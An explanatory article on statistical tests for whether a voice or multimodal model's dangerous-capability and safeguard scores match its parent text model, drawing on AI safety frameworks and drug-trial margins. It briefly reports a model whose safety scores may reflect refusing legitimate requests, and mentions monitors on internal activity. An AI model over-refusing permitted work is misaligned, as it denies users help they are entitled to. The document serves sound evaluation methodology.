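# Testing whether a new modality's risk scores match the parent text model

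## What it means to carry a text model's risk verdict to a new modality

A modality is the form in which an AI model takes input or gives output, such as text, speech, images or video. Developers often build a text model first, test it for dangerous abilities such as helping with biological weapons or hacking, and later release a version that can listen and speak or work with pictures. Instead of repeating every test, they may state that their risk verdict on the text model, the *parent model*, still holds for the new version. They are in effect predicting scores that nobody has measured. An investigator can check that prediction with an equivalence test, a statistical procedure for showing that two scores differ by no more than an amount the investigator fixed in advance. Before running the test, the investigator has to decide what it should show and about which model.

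### Frameworks, thresholds and system cards

In a safety framework, a developer publicly states which dangerous abilities it looks for in its models, how it looks for them, and what it will do if it finds one. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and the risks from models that can do AI research or evade oversight.

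Frameworks are built around risk thresholds, levels of ability that trigger extra precautions. Google's main thresholds, its Critical Capability Levels, mark the point at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A *High* model significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, while a *Critical* model opens an unprecedented one. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It commits to having safeguards in place before it releases a High model and during development of a Critical one. OpenAI first placed a model at the Critical level in September 2026, when it classified Astra as Critical for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra*.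 In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework.

Most thresholds are described in words rather than numbers. OpenAI's High level for biology, for example, is meaningful help to a novice in creating a known biological or chemical threat, which is not equivalent to any test score. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that the evaluation organisation METR wrote for developers to adapt, does set a numerical threshold for cyber risk. A model reaches it if it solves, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. In practice, developers use judgement to decide whether test scores show that a model has reached a threshold described in words. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests beforehand, and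 the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of its leaders, weighs the results alongside any other evidence. The resulting judgement about whether the model reaches the threshold is the risk verdict.

The developer publishes the verdict in a system card (Google calls it a model card), a report released with the model that covers its limitations, mitigations and safety results.

### Why developers do not repeat every test

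Some of the tests are expensive. OpenAI's deeper investigations can include red-teaming by human experts, who try to get harmful help from the model, and studies in biological laboratories. Other tests make little sense for the new version. A hacking test that requires the model to run code has no obvious counterpart for a voice model that cannot run code, like those in OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) at launch.

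The frameworks also allow a developer to carry over an earlier verdict in some cases. Google commits to a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. It repeats the assessment for a later version only if that version has meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance, and if Google believes the change could undermine its reasons for calling the risk acceptable. To decide, it considers the version's provenance, size, modality and general benchmark scores, and it may run lighter versions of the dangerous-capability tests. Under OpenAI's looser rule, when the company fine-tunes or compresses a model it has already judged below High, or trains a smaller model from it, the result ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe that capability has risen significantly.

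The European Union's Code of Practice, which providers of the most advanced models can voluntarily follow to meet their duties under the AI Act, contains the most explicit version of this idea. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part online. Providers do not have to repeat earlier assessments that are still appropriate. They also do not have to use independent external evaluators if they can class a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has passed assessment. To do this, they must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question, find that it scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, and know of no other difference that would materially raise the risk. Comparing scores addresses only the benchmark condition.

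A new modality can still matter to risk. The code lists the capability to process multiple modalities as a potential source of systemic risk, and Google names modality among the things it checks. Adding speech is therefore a reason to reassess the model's risks, though not necessarily all of them. The developer is responsible for showing that the change is immaterial.

### Three claims that sound alike

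"The verdict still holds" can mean at least three things. Let $p_T$ be the parent's true score on some test of a dangerous ability and $p_N$ the new version's. Let $c$ be the score at which the developer would judge the threshold reached, and $m$ the *margin*, the largest difference that the developer has declared unimportant in advance. The claims are then:

- The new version scores the same as the parent: $|p_N - p_T| \le m$.
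- The new version scores no higher than the parent: $p_N - p_T \le m$.
- The new version stays below the threshold: $p_N < c$.

Some made-up numbers show how far these can come apart. Take a threshold of 50% and a margin of 5 percentage points.

| Parent | New version | Same score? | No higher? | Below threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | no | yes | yes |
| 30% | 40% | no | no | yes |
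| 47% | 51% | yes | yes | no |

Concluding that a model is below a threshold requires only the third claim. The bottom row shows the dangerous case, where the two models are equivalent by the developer's own definition but the new one is above the threshold. "No higher than the parent" implies "below the threshold" only when the parent is more than the margin below the threshold, that is, when $p_T + m < c$. A margin of 5 points is harmless with a parent at 30%, but with a parent at 47% the developer has to shrink the margin or test against the threshold directly.

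A new modality doesn't need the same score as its parent text model for the risk verdict to carry over. A voice model that scores much lower than its parent on designing pathogens is no cause for alarm, unless the score is low only because the testers did a poor job of drawing out its ability.

The published rules mostly concern the middle claim. Google's criterion is a material *increase*, and the EU code's is that scores be "lower than or equal to (within a negligible margin of error)" those of the reference model. Developers then infer the third claim from the middle one, as Google DeepMind did for the speech models in *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026). This inference is sound if the parent's distance from the threshold is known and the margin of error is no larger than that distance.

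When the parent model has already crossed the High threshold, the verdict instead has two parts: the model has not reached Critical, and its safeguards are good enough for release. OpenAI wrote in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. Such a precautionary verdict is easy to extend to a voice version, because the developer only has to keep treating the new model as High. The safeguards are then the part that needs testing.

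### Two kinds of score

A *dangerous-capability score* is the share of tasks a model completes on a test of a harmful ability. A higher score of this kind means more risk, just as a burglar who can open six of ten house locks is a greater threat than one who can open three.

A *safeguard score* is the share of test prompts on which a model behaves safely, so a lower score means more risk. Similarly, if a cashier turns away 95 of 100 under-age customers trying to buy alcohol one month and 80 of 100 the next, more children get alcohol.

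If a voice version scores 10 points below its parent on both capability and safeguard tests, the drop in capability is reassuring, but the drop in safeguards is a problem. Averaging the two scores would hide this difference. OpenAI reports them separately, with a Capabilities Report on what a model can do and a Safeguards Report on the measures meant to prevent those capabilities from causing harm.

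Refusals can also distort capability scores. A model that refuses to answer a question about pathogens fails the item, and a careless scorer will record the refusal as ignorance. For this reason, OpenAI aims to run its capability tests on a variant of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds. If a developer tested such a variant of the parent text model but left the voice version's refusals intact, the voice version would look less capable than it is.

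### Three arrangements, three objects under test

"The voice version" may be any of several different things, and a parent's scores are worth more for some of them than for others.

A single network can accept several modalities. Software converts sound into numerical units that the network can process alongside text, and the same weights (the learned numbers that determine the network's output) handle both. Google describes its Gemini 3 series as "natively multimodal" in this sense. A tester can give such a model the same task in writing and in speech, and any real difference in score comes from the input route. Perhaps the model misidentifies a spoken chemical name, or perhaps its safety training is less effective for speech. If users can still type, the old text scores also still apply to the product. But if the developer trains the audio version further, its weights change, and the text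 scores then describe a closely related model instead.

A separately trained voice model has its own weights, so the text model's scores are only a point of comparison and don't limit what the voice model can do. The voice model may well be weaker, but its developer has to measure this before relying on it. The test evaluates the whole new model, so a difference in scores combines the effect of speech with the effects of every other difference between the two networks.

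A delegating voice model runs the conversation itself and hands hard requests to a text model. OpenAI's GPT-Live models can do this. The voice model alone and the combined system need separate tests, because a result for one does not establish the result for the other. The combined system's score on a biology question depends on whether the voice model passes the question on, how it words the request, and how much of the answer is lost when it is spoken aloud. Testing without delegation leaves out these effects, but testing with it can make a weak voice model look strong. OpenAI's threshold verdict for GPT-Live covers the models without delegation, whereas its published content-safety tests cover them with it. Signatories of the EU code recognise that risk assessment should consider the system architecture and other software around a model, as far as they can foresee it, which is another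 reason to test the combined system. A result for that system may no longer hold if the developer later connects a stronger text model, even if the voice model has not changed.

### The statistical vocabulary

All the claims above are about true scores, but a test only estimates them. The glossary of the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (PDF edition, 2025) lists large enough samples and measures of statistical significance among the ways to show that an evaluation is sound, but it sets no figure for either.

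Suppose a developer gives a voice model 100 hacking tasks, the model completes 38, and the threshold is 50%. The 100 tasks are a *sample* of the much larger set of such tasks that somebody might give the model. The model's true score is the share of that larger set it would complete. It might have completed 34 or 43 of a different 100 tasks.

The *standard error* measures how far a sample's score typically falls from the true score because of random sampling. For a share $p$ of $n$ independent tasks, its estimate is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Here that is $\sqrt{0.38 \times 0.62/100} \approx 0.049$, or 4.9 percentage points.

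A *confidence interval* turns this into a range. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, which here is from 28.5% to 47.5%. The "95%" means that if the developer drew many samples and computed an interval from each, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true score.

The *null hypothesis* is the statement that researchers try to reject with a test. For a developer who wants to show that the model is below the threshold, the null hypothesis is that its true score is 50% or more. The *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as unfavourable to the null hypothesis as the one observed, if the null hypothesis were true. If the model completes 38 of 100 tasks, the p-value is about 0.01, because a model with a true score of exactly 50% would complete 38 or fewer about once in a hundred samples. By convention, researchers reject the null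 hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05 and call the result statistically significant. The p-value is not the probability that the model is over the threshold, because the calculation assumes that the model is exactly at the threshold.

If the sample is half as large, a model that completes 19 of 50 tasks has the same score, 38%, but the standard error grows to 6.9 points, the interval widens to between 24.5% and 51.5%, and the p-value rises to about 0.06. The developer can no longer reject the null hypothesis, but this doesn't show that the model is over the threshold. The test was too small to settle the question, and the same may be true of a comparison that finds no significant difference between a voice model and its parent.

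## Equivalence, non-inferiority and non-superiority tests

### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Suppose a parent text model completes 40 of 100 hacking tasks and its voice version completes 50 of another 100. The standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{0.4 \times 0.6/100 + 0.5 \times 0.5/100} = 0.07$, or 7 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −3.7 to +23.7 points. The interval contains zero and the p-value is about 0.15, so the difference is not statistically significant. But this doesn't show that the models are equally dangerous, because the voice version could well be 15 or even 20 points better at hacking.

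Medical researchers have often mistaken a non-significant result for evidence of no difference. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial that compared a drug with injections for patients with bleeding veins. The researchers had reported needing 1,800 patients but studied only 100, which gave them a 5% chance of detecting the difference they considered worthwhile. They found no significant difference and declared the treatments equally effective, although their 95% confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points. In another example, only five of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack found a significant benefit, but together the trials showed a 22% reduction in deaths. According to Altman and Bland, the weak individual results long delayed recognition of the treatment's value.

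AI safety reports use similar wording. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the new model generally handled disallowed requests containing images better than the previous one, and that "the regression on hate is not statistically significant". From that statement alone, a reader can't tell whether the true drop in this safeguard score might be 1 point or 10. For its tests of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), OpenAI does give 95% intervals, which show how large a drop on those tests might be.

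Treating a non-significant difference as proof that two models are the same also rewards bad testing. With ten tasks per model, even 4 successes against 7 would not be a significant difference, so a developer could appear to show sameness by running fewer tasks.

### How an equivalence test works

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. Its null hypothesis is that the difference is at least as large as the margin, rather than that there is no difference, as in an ordinary test. A developer whose data are too weak to reject the null hypothesis must therefore keep assuming that the models differ.

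The standard procedure is two one-sided tests, or TOST, which Schuirmann published in 1987. Let $\Delta = p_N - p_T$ be the true difference between the new version's score and the parent's, $d$ the observed difference, $s$ its standard error and $m$ the margin. For reasonably large samples, the steps are:

1. State two null hypotheses. The lower null is that the new version scores worse by at least the margin ($\Delta \le -m$), and the upper null is that it scores better by at least the margin ($\Delta \ge m$).
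2. Compute a statistic for each: $z_{\text{lower}} = (d + m)/s$ and $z_{\text{upper}} = (d - m)/s$.
3. Reject the lower null if $z_{\text{lower}} > 1.645$ and the upper null if $z_{\text{upper}} < -1.645$. Each cut-off corresponds to a one-sided test at the 5% level.
4. Declare equivalence only if both nulls are rejected.

The p-value for the whole procedure is the larger of the two, as the statistical software company SAS explains in its documentation.

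Suppose a voice version scores 1.5 points above its parent, with a standard error of 2 points, and the margin is 5 points. Then $z_{\text{lower}} = 3.25$ (p = 0.0006) and $z_{\text{upper}} = -1.75$ (p = 0.04), so the developer can reject both nulls and declare equivalence. In the hacking example above, the same margin gives $z_{\text{upper}} = +0.71$ and a p-value of 0.76, which is far too high to reject the upper null.

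Researchers who run several tests usually have to make each one stricter, because every extra test is another chance of a false positive. TOST needs no such correction. The true difference cannot lie beyond both ends of the margin, so at most one of the two nulls is true, and the chance of wrongly rejecting it is at most 5%. Claiming equivalence also requires rejecting the other null, which can only make a false claim rarer.

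The developer can run the same test more simply with a 90% confidence interval. Rearranging the two conditions gives $d - 1.645s > -m$ and $d + 1.645s < m$, where the left-hand sides are the two ends of that interval. The developer can therefore declare equivalence exactly when the interval lies between $-m$ and $m$. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each one-sided test leaves out 5% at its own end. Using a 95% interval would mean running each test at 2.5%. In the example, the 90% interval, from −1.8 to +4.8, fits inside the margin, but the 95% interval, from −2.4 to +5.4, does not.

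The interval form also shows when a study cannot establish equivalence. If $1.645s$ is larger than the margin, the interval cannot fit within the margin on both sides of zero, even if the observed difference is zero. With 100 separate tasks per model and scores near 50%, the 90% interval extends 11.6 points either side of the observed difference, so the developer could not establish equivalence within 5 points.

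### Different and equivalent at the same time

A difference test and an equivalence test answer separate questions, so there are four possible combinations of results. These invented examples use a margin of 5 points:

| Observed difference | 95% interval | 90% interval | Different from zero? | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1.0 | −1.9 to +3.9 | −1.5 to +3.5 | no | yes |
| +2.5 | +0.5 to +4.5 | +0.9 to +4.1 | yes | yes |
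| +9.0 | +5.1 to +12.9 | +5.7 to +12.3 | yes | no |
| +3.0 | −4.8 to +10.8 | −3.6 to +9.6 | no | no |

The model with the 2.5-point difference does score higher than its parent, but by less than the developer has declared important. Large studies often produce this result because they can detect tiny differences. The 3-point and 9-point results both count as "not equivalent", but the first is inconclusive, while the second is good evidence of a change larger than the margin. The developer should therefore publish the interval as well as the verdict.

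Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *NOLLI*, compared how well 12 AI models solve logic puzzles in English and Korean, and found differences that were real but within the equivalence margin. A language is not a modality, but the problem is the same, because both comparisons test whether a model does equally well when the same task is given in another form. They fixed the margin in advance at 10 points, matching the tolerance they had used to sort puzzles by difficulty. On eight puzzle types, with 2,400 puzzles in each language, the gaps ranged from 2.7 points in favour of Korean to 5.0 in favour of English, and all 12 models passed TOST.

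For three of the puzzle types, each English puzzle had an exact Korean counterpart, which gave 900 pairs per model. Choi and colleagues also ran McNemar's test, which checks for a difference between paired yes-or-no results, and got p-values below 0.05 for four models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemini 3.1 did better in English, by 4.8, 3.3 and 2.4 points, while EXAONE-4.0 did 3.2 points better in Korean. With 12 models and no correction for multiple tests, one of these differences could easily be due to chance. A paired version of TOST still found performance in the two languages equivalent for all 12 models, with a largest p-value of 0.0025.

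These verdicts depend heavily on the margin. The published p-values imply a standard error of about 1.9 points for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and a 90% interval from roughly +1.8 to +7.8. That interval is within a 10-point margin, but the model would have failed with a margin of 5. Qwen3.5-9B would also have failed because its interval reached just past 5, even though its 2.1-point gap was not significant (p = 0.29). A margin that suits a puzzle benchmark may be far too wide for a test of bioweapons knowledge, and a developer has to justify the margin for that test separately.

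An equivalence result also applies only to the kind of task tested. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 74.3% of cipher puzzles in English but 5.7% of a Korean version that required it to take written syllables apart. Choi and colleagues deliberately excluded these puzzles, which are not direct translations, from the equivalence test.

### Matching the test to the claim

Most risk verdicts depend on change in only one direction. For a dangerous-capability score, the developer has to rule out a rise with a *non-superiority test*, the upper half of TOST. For a safeguard score, the developer has to rule out a fall with a *non-inferiority test*, the lower half. Each test uses a 5% significance level and needs only one end of the 90% confidence interval.

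| Claim | Test | What the developer must show |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability is no higher than the parent's | non-superiority | upper end of the interval is below $+m$ |
| Safeguards are no weaker than the parent's | non-inferiority | lower end of the interval is above $-m$ |
| The scores are the same | equivalence | both ends are inside the margin |
| The new version is below the threshold | one-sided test against the threshold | upper end of the interval for the new score is below $c$ |

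A voice version might score 8 points below its parent on both hacking and refusing harmful requests. If the 90% interval for the hacking difference runs from −13 to −3, the model easily passes a non-superiority test with a 5-point margin. If the interval for the refusal difference runs from −11 to −5.5, the model fails a non-inferiority test with the same margin, and the developer has found a serious weakness. A developer who ran only equivalence tests would report two failures and miss that the lower hacking score is harmless.

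The developer has to choose the direction before seeing the results, because statistical software can compute all three p-values from a single estimate. In an example from *Equivalence Tests*, part of the manual for the statistics package marginaleffects, the estimate is 19.7 with a standard error of 1, and the range of interest is 17 to 18. The non-inferiority test gives a p-value of 0.004, while the non-superiority and equivalence tests both give 0.95, so an analyst who chose the test afterwards could report a success.

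### What the second side adds

A much lower dangerous-capability score is reassuring only if the model was tested properly, because poor testing makes a non-superiority test easier to pass. The model may have misheard technical terms, run out of time while speaking, or had fewer attempts than the parent. In the extreme case, if a tester accidentally played static to the model, it would score zero and pass.

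A voice version that scores 30 points below its parent would fail the lower half of TOST, and the developer would have to find out why. The drop may be real, for example because the voice model is a much smaller network, in which case the non-superiority result is enough to support the risk verdict. But if the testers failed to draw out the model's ability, a determined user might do better, and the low score is not evidence of safety. A sensible plan is to make non-superiority the deciding test and treat a failure on the lower side as a reason to investigate before relying on it. The lower margin can be wider than the upper one, because only a fairly large drop in capability suggests a broken test.

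For safeguard scores, an increase is the suspicious result. A voice model that fails to understand a harmful request may give a useless answer that the scorer counts as safe, and a model that refuses nearly everything will get an excellent score. OpenAI noted that some of the high jailbreak-resistance scores of GPT-6 Luna, a smaller relative of Astra, may reflect a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones. Testing the voice version on harmless requests too would expose over-refusal.

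Two sets of scores can pass both sides of an equivalence test simply because the scoring method cannot detect differences. Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026), in *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, found that professional translators gave equivalent scores, within 3 points out of 100, to coherent documents and to documents stitched together from different systems' translations. Yet when raters compared such passages directly, they picked the coherent one 87.3% of the time, so the scoring method had missed a detectable difference.

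### When the parent is already above a threshold

So far the parent has been a model with a reassuring risk verdict, but OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI defines a Critical model as one that can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

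If OpenAI released a voice version of Astra and also treated it as Critical, showing that it was no better at hacking than Astra would add very little. On some tests, that result would be guaranteed because Astra already has the maximum score. For example, it scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can turn known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks.

The useful tests are non-inferiority tests of the safeguards. For Astra, these include trained refusals, monitors that block harmful answers, and a system that looks for unauthorised actions by the model. Some of the monitors don't transfer automatically because they use patterns in the model's internal activity. These patterns differ between models, so OpenAI trains and tunes the monitors separately for each one. A voice version with its own weights would therefore need its own versions of these monitors,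 which would have to be tested again.

OpenAI has made a similar argument for a new product, though not for a new modality. At the end of September 2026 it launched "dots", always-on agents powered by Astra. It carried over the Critical verdict and compared how often its safeguards blocked harmful cyber requests in dots and in Codex, its coding agent. The block rate was 92% in both products for exploit development and simulated attacks, and 87.5% in dots and 85% in Codex for high-risk cyber activity.

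OpenAI gives no margin, sample size or interval in its discussion of these rates, so it is unclear how reassuring they are. If each of the high-risk rates came from 40 separate requests, the standard error of the difference would be 7.7 points and the lower end of the 90% interval would be about −10, so dots would fail a non-inferiority test with a 5-point margin despite having the better observed score. With 400 requests each, the lower end would be −1.5 and dots would pass.

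A developer may instead want to argue that the new version is too weak to share the parent's Critical rating. The developer then has to show that the new version is below the Critical threshold. Showing that it is weaker than the parent isn't enough, because a model can be much weaker than Astra and still be Critical. Any doubt about how well the new version was tested now counts heavily against the developer's claim.

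The answer can also differ between risk areas. OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology but not Critical, so a voice version would still need a capability test there. One of the biology tests involves predicting which altered virus shells will assemble properly. Astra scored 0.528 on it, and OpenAI's provisional Critical threshold is 0.600, so a non-superiority margin for that test would have to be smaller than the gap of 0.072.

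### The Bayesian alternative

All these tests control how often a developer would make a false claim over many studies. Most people want to know the probability that this particular voice model is within the margin of its parent, which a Bayesian analysis gives and these tests do not. The analyst starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution describing their beliefs about the difference before the study, and updates it with the data to get a *posterior*. The share of the posterior between $-m$ and $m$ is the probability that the models are equivalent. The developer might require this probability to exceed 95%.

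If the prior is flat, meaning that it favours no value of the difference over any other, the posterior is approximately a normal distribution centred on $d$ with standard deviation $s$. For the earlier example, with a difference of 1.5 points, a standard error of 2 and a margin of 5, the probability is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{5 - 1.5}{2}\right) - \Phi\left(\frac{-5 - 1.5}{2}\right) \approx 0.96,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is exactly 1 minus the sum of the two TOST p-values. Since TOST requires only that each p-value be below 0.05, whereas the Bayesian rule requires their sum to be below 0.05, the Bayesian rule is slightly stricter here. In practice the two will nearly always agree.

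The Bayesian method produces statements such as "there is a 96% chance that the difference is under 5 points", which a safety committee can use more easily than a rejected null hypothesis. The committee can also demand a higher probability where the possible harm is worse. The same posterior gives the probability that capability has risen by more than the margin. An informative prior lets the developer use evidence from earlier voice models, which is valuable when good test items are scarce.

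A Bayesian analysis can use prior knowledge, but this is also the main objection to it. Suppose the voice version scores 6 points above its parent, with a standard error of 3. With a flat prior, the probability that the true difference is within 5 points is 37%. But if the developer is confident beforehand that modality hardly matters, and uses a normal prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 2 points, the probability becomes 97%. The developer could then confidently claim equivalence even though the observed difference is outside the margin. Developers have an interest in choosing such a prior, and an outsider may find it hard to prove them wrong. Requiring a 95% posterior probability of equivalence also doesn't guarantee that false claims will be rare, because how often they occur depends on the prior too.

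For a developer assessing its own product, a one-sided test or TOST is therefore the better basis for the decision. The posterior is a useful supplement if the developer publishes the prior before testing and also reports the result under a flat prior. If the two priors lead to different verdicts, the study's data are not enough to settle the question.

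## How large a difference to allow

The margin can decide the result of an equivalence test, as the puzzle study by Choi and colleagues showed. A developer that picks a wide margin may approve a voice version that is noticeably more dangerous than its parent, while a narrow margin requires a much larger test, a tradeoff drug regulators have faced for decades.

### How drug regulators set margins

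A company that wants to sell a generic copy of a drug can usually compare it with the original in volunteers instead of proving again that the drug works. The company measures the total amount of drug that reaches the blood and the peak concentration. Regulators accept the copy as *bioequivalent* if, for both measures, the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the copy's average to the original's lies between 80% and 125%. This is TOST on a ratio scale. The upper limit is 1/0.80, so swapping the two products would not change the verdict. The limits rest on a convention that a 20% difference in exposure is too small to matter for most drugs. For drugs whose useful and harmful doses are close together, European regulators narrow the range to about 90–111%.

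A company with a new drug does have to show that it works. If an effective treatment for a deadly disease already exists, giving some patients a placebo would be unethical, so the company compares the new drug with the existing one in a non-inferiority trial. The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), guidance from the US drug regulator, describes a *fixed-margin method* for such trials, which uses two quantities:

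- $M_1$ is the whole effect of the existing drug compared with a placebo. A new drug that is worse than the existing one by this much may do nothing at all.
- $M_2$ is the largest part of that effect that the new drug may lose. It is a clinical judgement and can never exceed $M_1$.

The trial has no placebo group, so the company has to estimate $M_1$ from earlier trials. It typically takes the lower end of the 95% confidence interval, in case those trials overstated the effect.

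The FDA used this method for reteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack. In earlier trials, the older drug streptokinase had cut the death rate by 2.6 percentage points, with a lower bound of 2.1 points. The agency used the lower bound as $M_1$ and decided that reteplase could lose at most half of it, so $M_2$ was 1.05 points. The INJECT trial ruled out an increase in the death rate of that size compared with streptokinase, and the agency approved reteplase.

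Half is customary for heart drugs partly because a stricter margin would usually make the trial too large to run. EFSPI, a federation of statisticians in the European drug industry, called the choice of fraction subjective in its comments on the 2010 draft of the guidance, and argued that ruling out a loss of $M_1$ should be enough to show that a drug works. Under the European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), a company that wants to show its drug is nearly as good as another cannot justify its margin by a fraction alone. It must also consider what the loss would mean for patients, since half of a very large effect could be a serious loss.

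### What AI testing lacks

AI developers can't copy either method directly. The bioequivalence rule works because the same drug at the same concentration in the blood should have the same effect. Nobody has established such a link between benchmark scores and harm, and two models with the same score on a biology quiz could differ in how much they help someone make a weapon.

The fixed-margin method requires trials that measured an outcome people care about, such as deaths. The closest counterpart in AI is a human uplift study, in which some novices attempt a task with the model's help and others without it. Such a study measures how much the model improves their performance, but not how many more attacks would follow. A developer therefore cannot calculate how many extra points on a hacking test would correspond to an acceptable increase in harm.

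The European Medicines Agency also discusses trials that compare the safety of treatments, where the margin is the largest acceptable increase in the risk of a side effect. These trials are closer to the AI problem because the margin limits added risk rather than lost benefit. But most of the harms in AI safety frameworks have never happened, so an AI developer can't count them the way a drug company counts side effects.

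Developers do have risk thresholds, however. The distance between the parent's score and the threshold can take the place of $M_1$, since a larger rise would put the new version over the threshold. The developer can then allow the score to rise by only part of that distance, and this smaller amount takes the place of $M_2$.

### A margin from the distance to a threshold

Suppose a parent text model answers 180 of 300 hacking questions correctly, a score of 60%, and the developer would judge the threshold reached at 75%. The developer can set the margin in three steps:

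1. Calculate an upper bound for the parent's true score. The standard error is 2.8 points, so the one-sided 95% upper bound is $60 + 1.645 \times 2.83 \approx 64.7\%$.
2. Subtract the bound from the threshold, which leaves 10.3 points.
3. Decide how much of this distance the new version may use. Half gives 5.2 points, which the developer rounds down to 5.

If the developer had used the parent's observed score instead of the upper bound, the margin would have been 7.5 points, but this would not have accounted for the possibility that the parent's true score is closer to the threshold.

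The unused half is a reserve against errors that the confidence interval doesn't cover. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires providers to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, and the reasons it lists apply here too. Capabilities can improve after the assessment, testers may fail to draw out everything the model can do, and users may find ways around the safeguards. The code doesn't set a size for the margin, and half is an arbitrary choice. A developer that expects large gains from better prompting should keep more in reserve.

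When the parent is close to the threshold, this method may give a margin too small to use. A parent that scores 70% has an upper bound of 74.4%, so half the remaining distance to the threshold is 0.3 points, far less than a 300-question test can resolve. The developer might be tempted to use 5 points anyway because the test can resolve a difference that large. The European Medicines Agency calls this choosing an "arbitrary achievable margin" and advises companies to admit instead that they can't demonstrate the result to the expected standard.

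Regulators disagree about whether a product's other advantages can justify a wider margin. The FDA allows some flexibility if a drug has, for example, fewer serious side effects than existing treatments. The European Medicines Agency does not let a company use assumed advantages to justify a wider margin when it plans its trial. The European position suits tests for dangerous capabilities better, because the convenience of a voice assistant does not reduce the harm from a cyberattack.

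### Testing against the threshold directly

Now suppose the voice version scores 57% on an equally long test. Its one-sided 95% upper bound is about 61.7%, so the developer can conclude that the voice version is below the 75% threshold without comparing it to the parent.

The voice version also passes a non-superiority test. It scores 3 points below the parent, and if the two models answered separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference is 4.0 points. The upper end of the 90% interval is therefore +3.6 points, inside the 5-point margin. But this comparison supports a weaker conclusion than testing the voice version directly, because it includes the parent's sampling error as well as the voice version's. Adding 3.6 points to the parent's upper bound of 64.7% shows only that the voice version is below about 68.3%, whereas the direct test puts it below 61.7%.

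The developer doesn't need the comparison with the parent to reach a verdict on a test if the test has a numerical threshold, the developer has run it on the new version, and the testers drew out the new version's full ability. The comparison becomes useful when the developer wants to rely on evidence it hasn't collected again for the new version. If experts spent weeks trying to get weapons advice from the parent, similar scores for both versions on quicker tests give some reason to expect that the experts would get similar results from the voice version, whereas the voice version's scores alone would not.

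The comparison is also useful when there is no numerical threshold, which is usual because developers describe most thresholds in words. The European Commission requires providers to define "measurable" risk tiers but lets them express their risk estimates as labels such as "moderate" or "critical". A score of 75% on a hacking test might be alarming if experts had also used the model to break into a realistic network, but much less so if they had tried and failed.

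A developer can still set a margin in such cases. Before anyone sees the new scores, it can ask the people who made the original decision what score on each test would have made them reconsider, and use that score as the threshold in the calculation above. They accepted the parent on the evidence as a whole, so they have little reason to change their minds if a new version stays within these margins and nothing else important has changed.

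### Points, ratios and caps

A 5-point margin allows a larger relative change when scores are low. A model that goes from 60% to 65% has become slightly better, while one that goes from 1% to 6% succeeds six times as often. If an attacker can keep trying with the same chance of success each time, the change from 1% to 6% cuts the average number of attempts needed from 100 to about 17.

Drug regulators face the same problem. In an FDA example, a drug reduces the rate of treatment failure by a quarter in each of four studies. If 80% of patients on placebo fail treatment, the drug lowers the rate by 20 points, but if only 20% fail, it lowers the rate by 5 points. A 20-point margin based on the higher failure rate would be four times the drug's entire effect at the lower rate.

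Something similar happened with clot-dissolving drugs. As care for heart attacks improved, fewer patients on placebo died, and the FDA could no longer safely assume streptokinase's 2.1-point benefit, so it switched to ratios. When it assessed tenecteplase, the comparison drug, alteplase, was known to reduce the risk of death to at most 0.78 times the risk on placebo. To keep half of that reduction, tenecteplase's risk had to be at most 0.89 times the risk on placebo, so its death rate could be up to $0.89/0.78 = 1.14$ times that of alteplase. The trial's upper bound for this ratio was 1.104, and the FDA approved the drug.

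A developer can also use the *odds ratio*. The odds of success are $p/(1-p)$, so a score of 60% corresponds to odds of 1.5. The table shows how high a new version's true score could go under three possible margins:

| Parent's score | 5 points | Ratio of 1.25 | Odds ratio of 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 1.25% | 1.2% |
| 10% | 15% | 12.5% | 12.2% |
| 60% | 65% | 75% | 65.2% |
| 90% | 95% | no limit | 91.8% |

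In the hacking example, copying the 125% limit from bioequivalence would be a mistake because it would let the new version's score rise from the parent's 60% to 75%, exactly the threshold. Percentage points work well for scores in the middle of the range, while ratios and odds ratios are better for scores near the bottom.

Ratios are hard to estimate when scores are very low, because the test produces too few successes. If two models each complete 3 of 300 tasks, the observed ratio is 1, but an approximate 90% confidence interval extends up to 3.8. If the parent completes none, the ratio is undefined.

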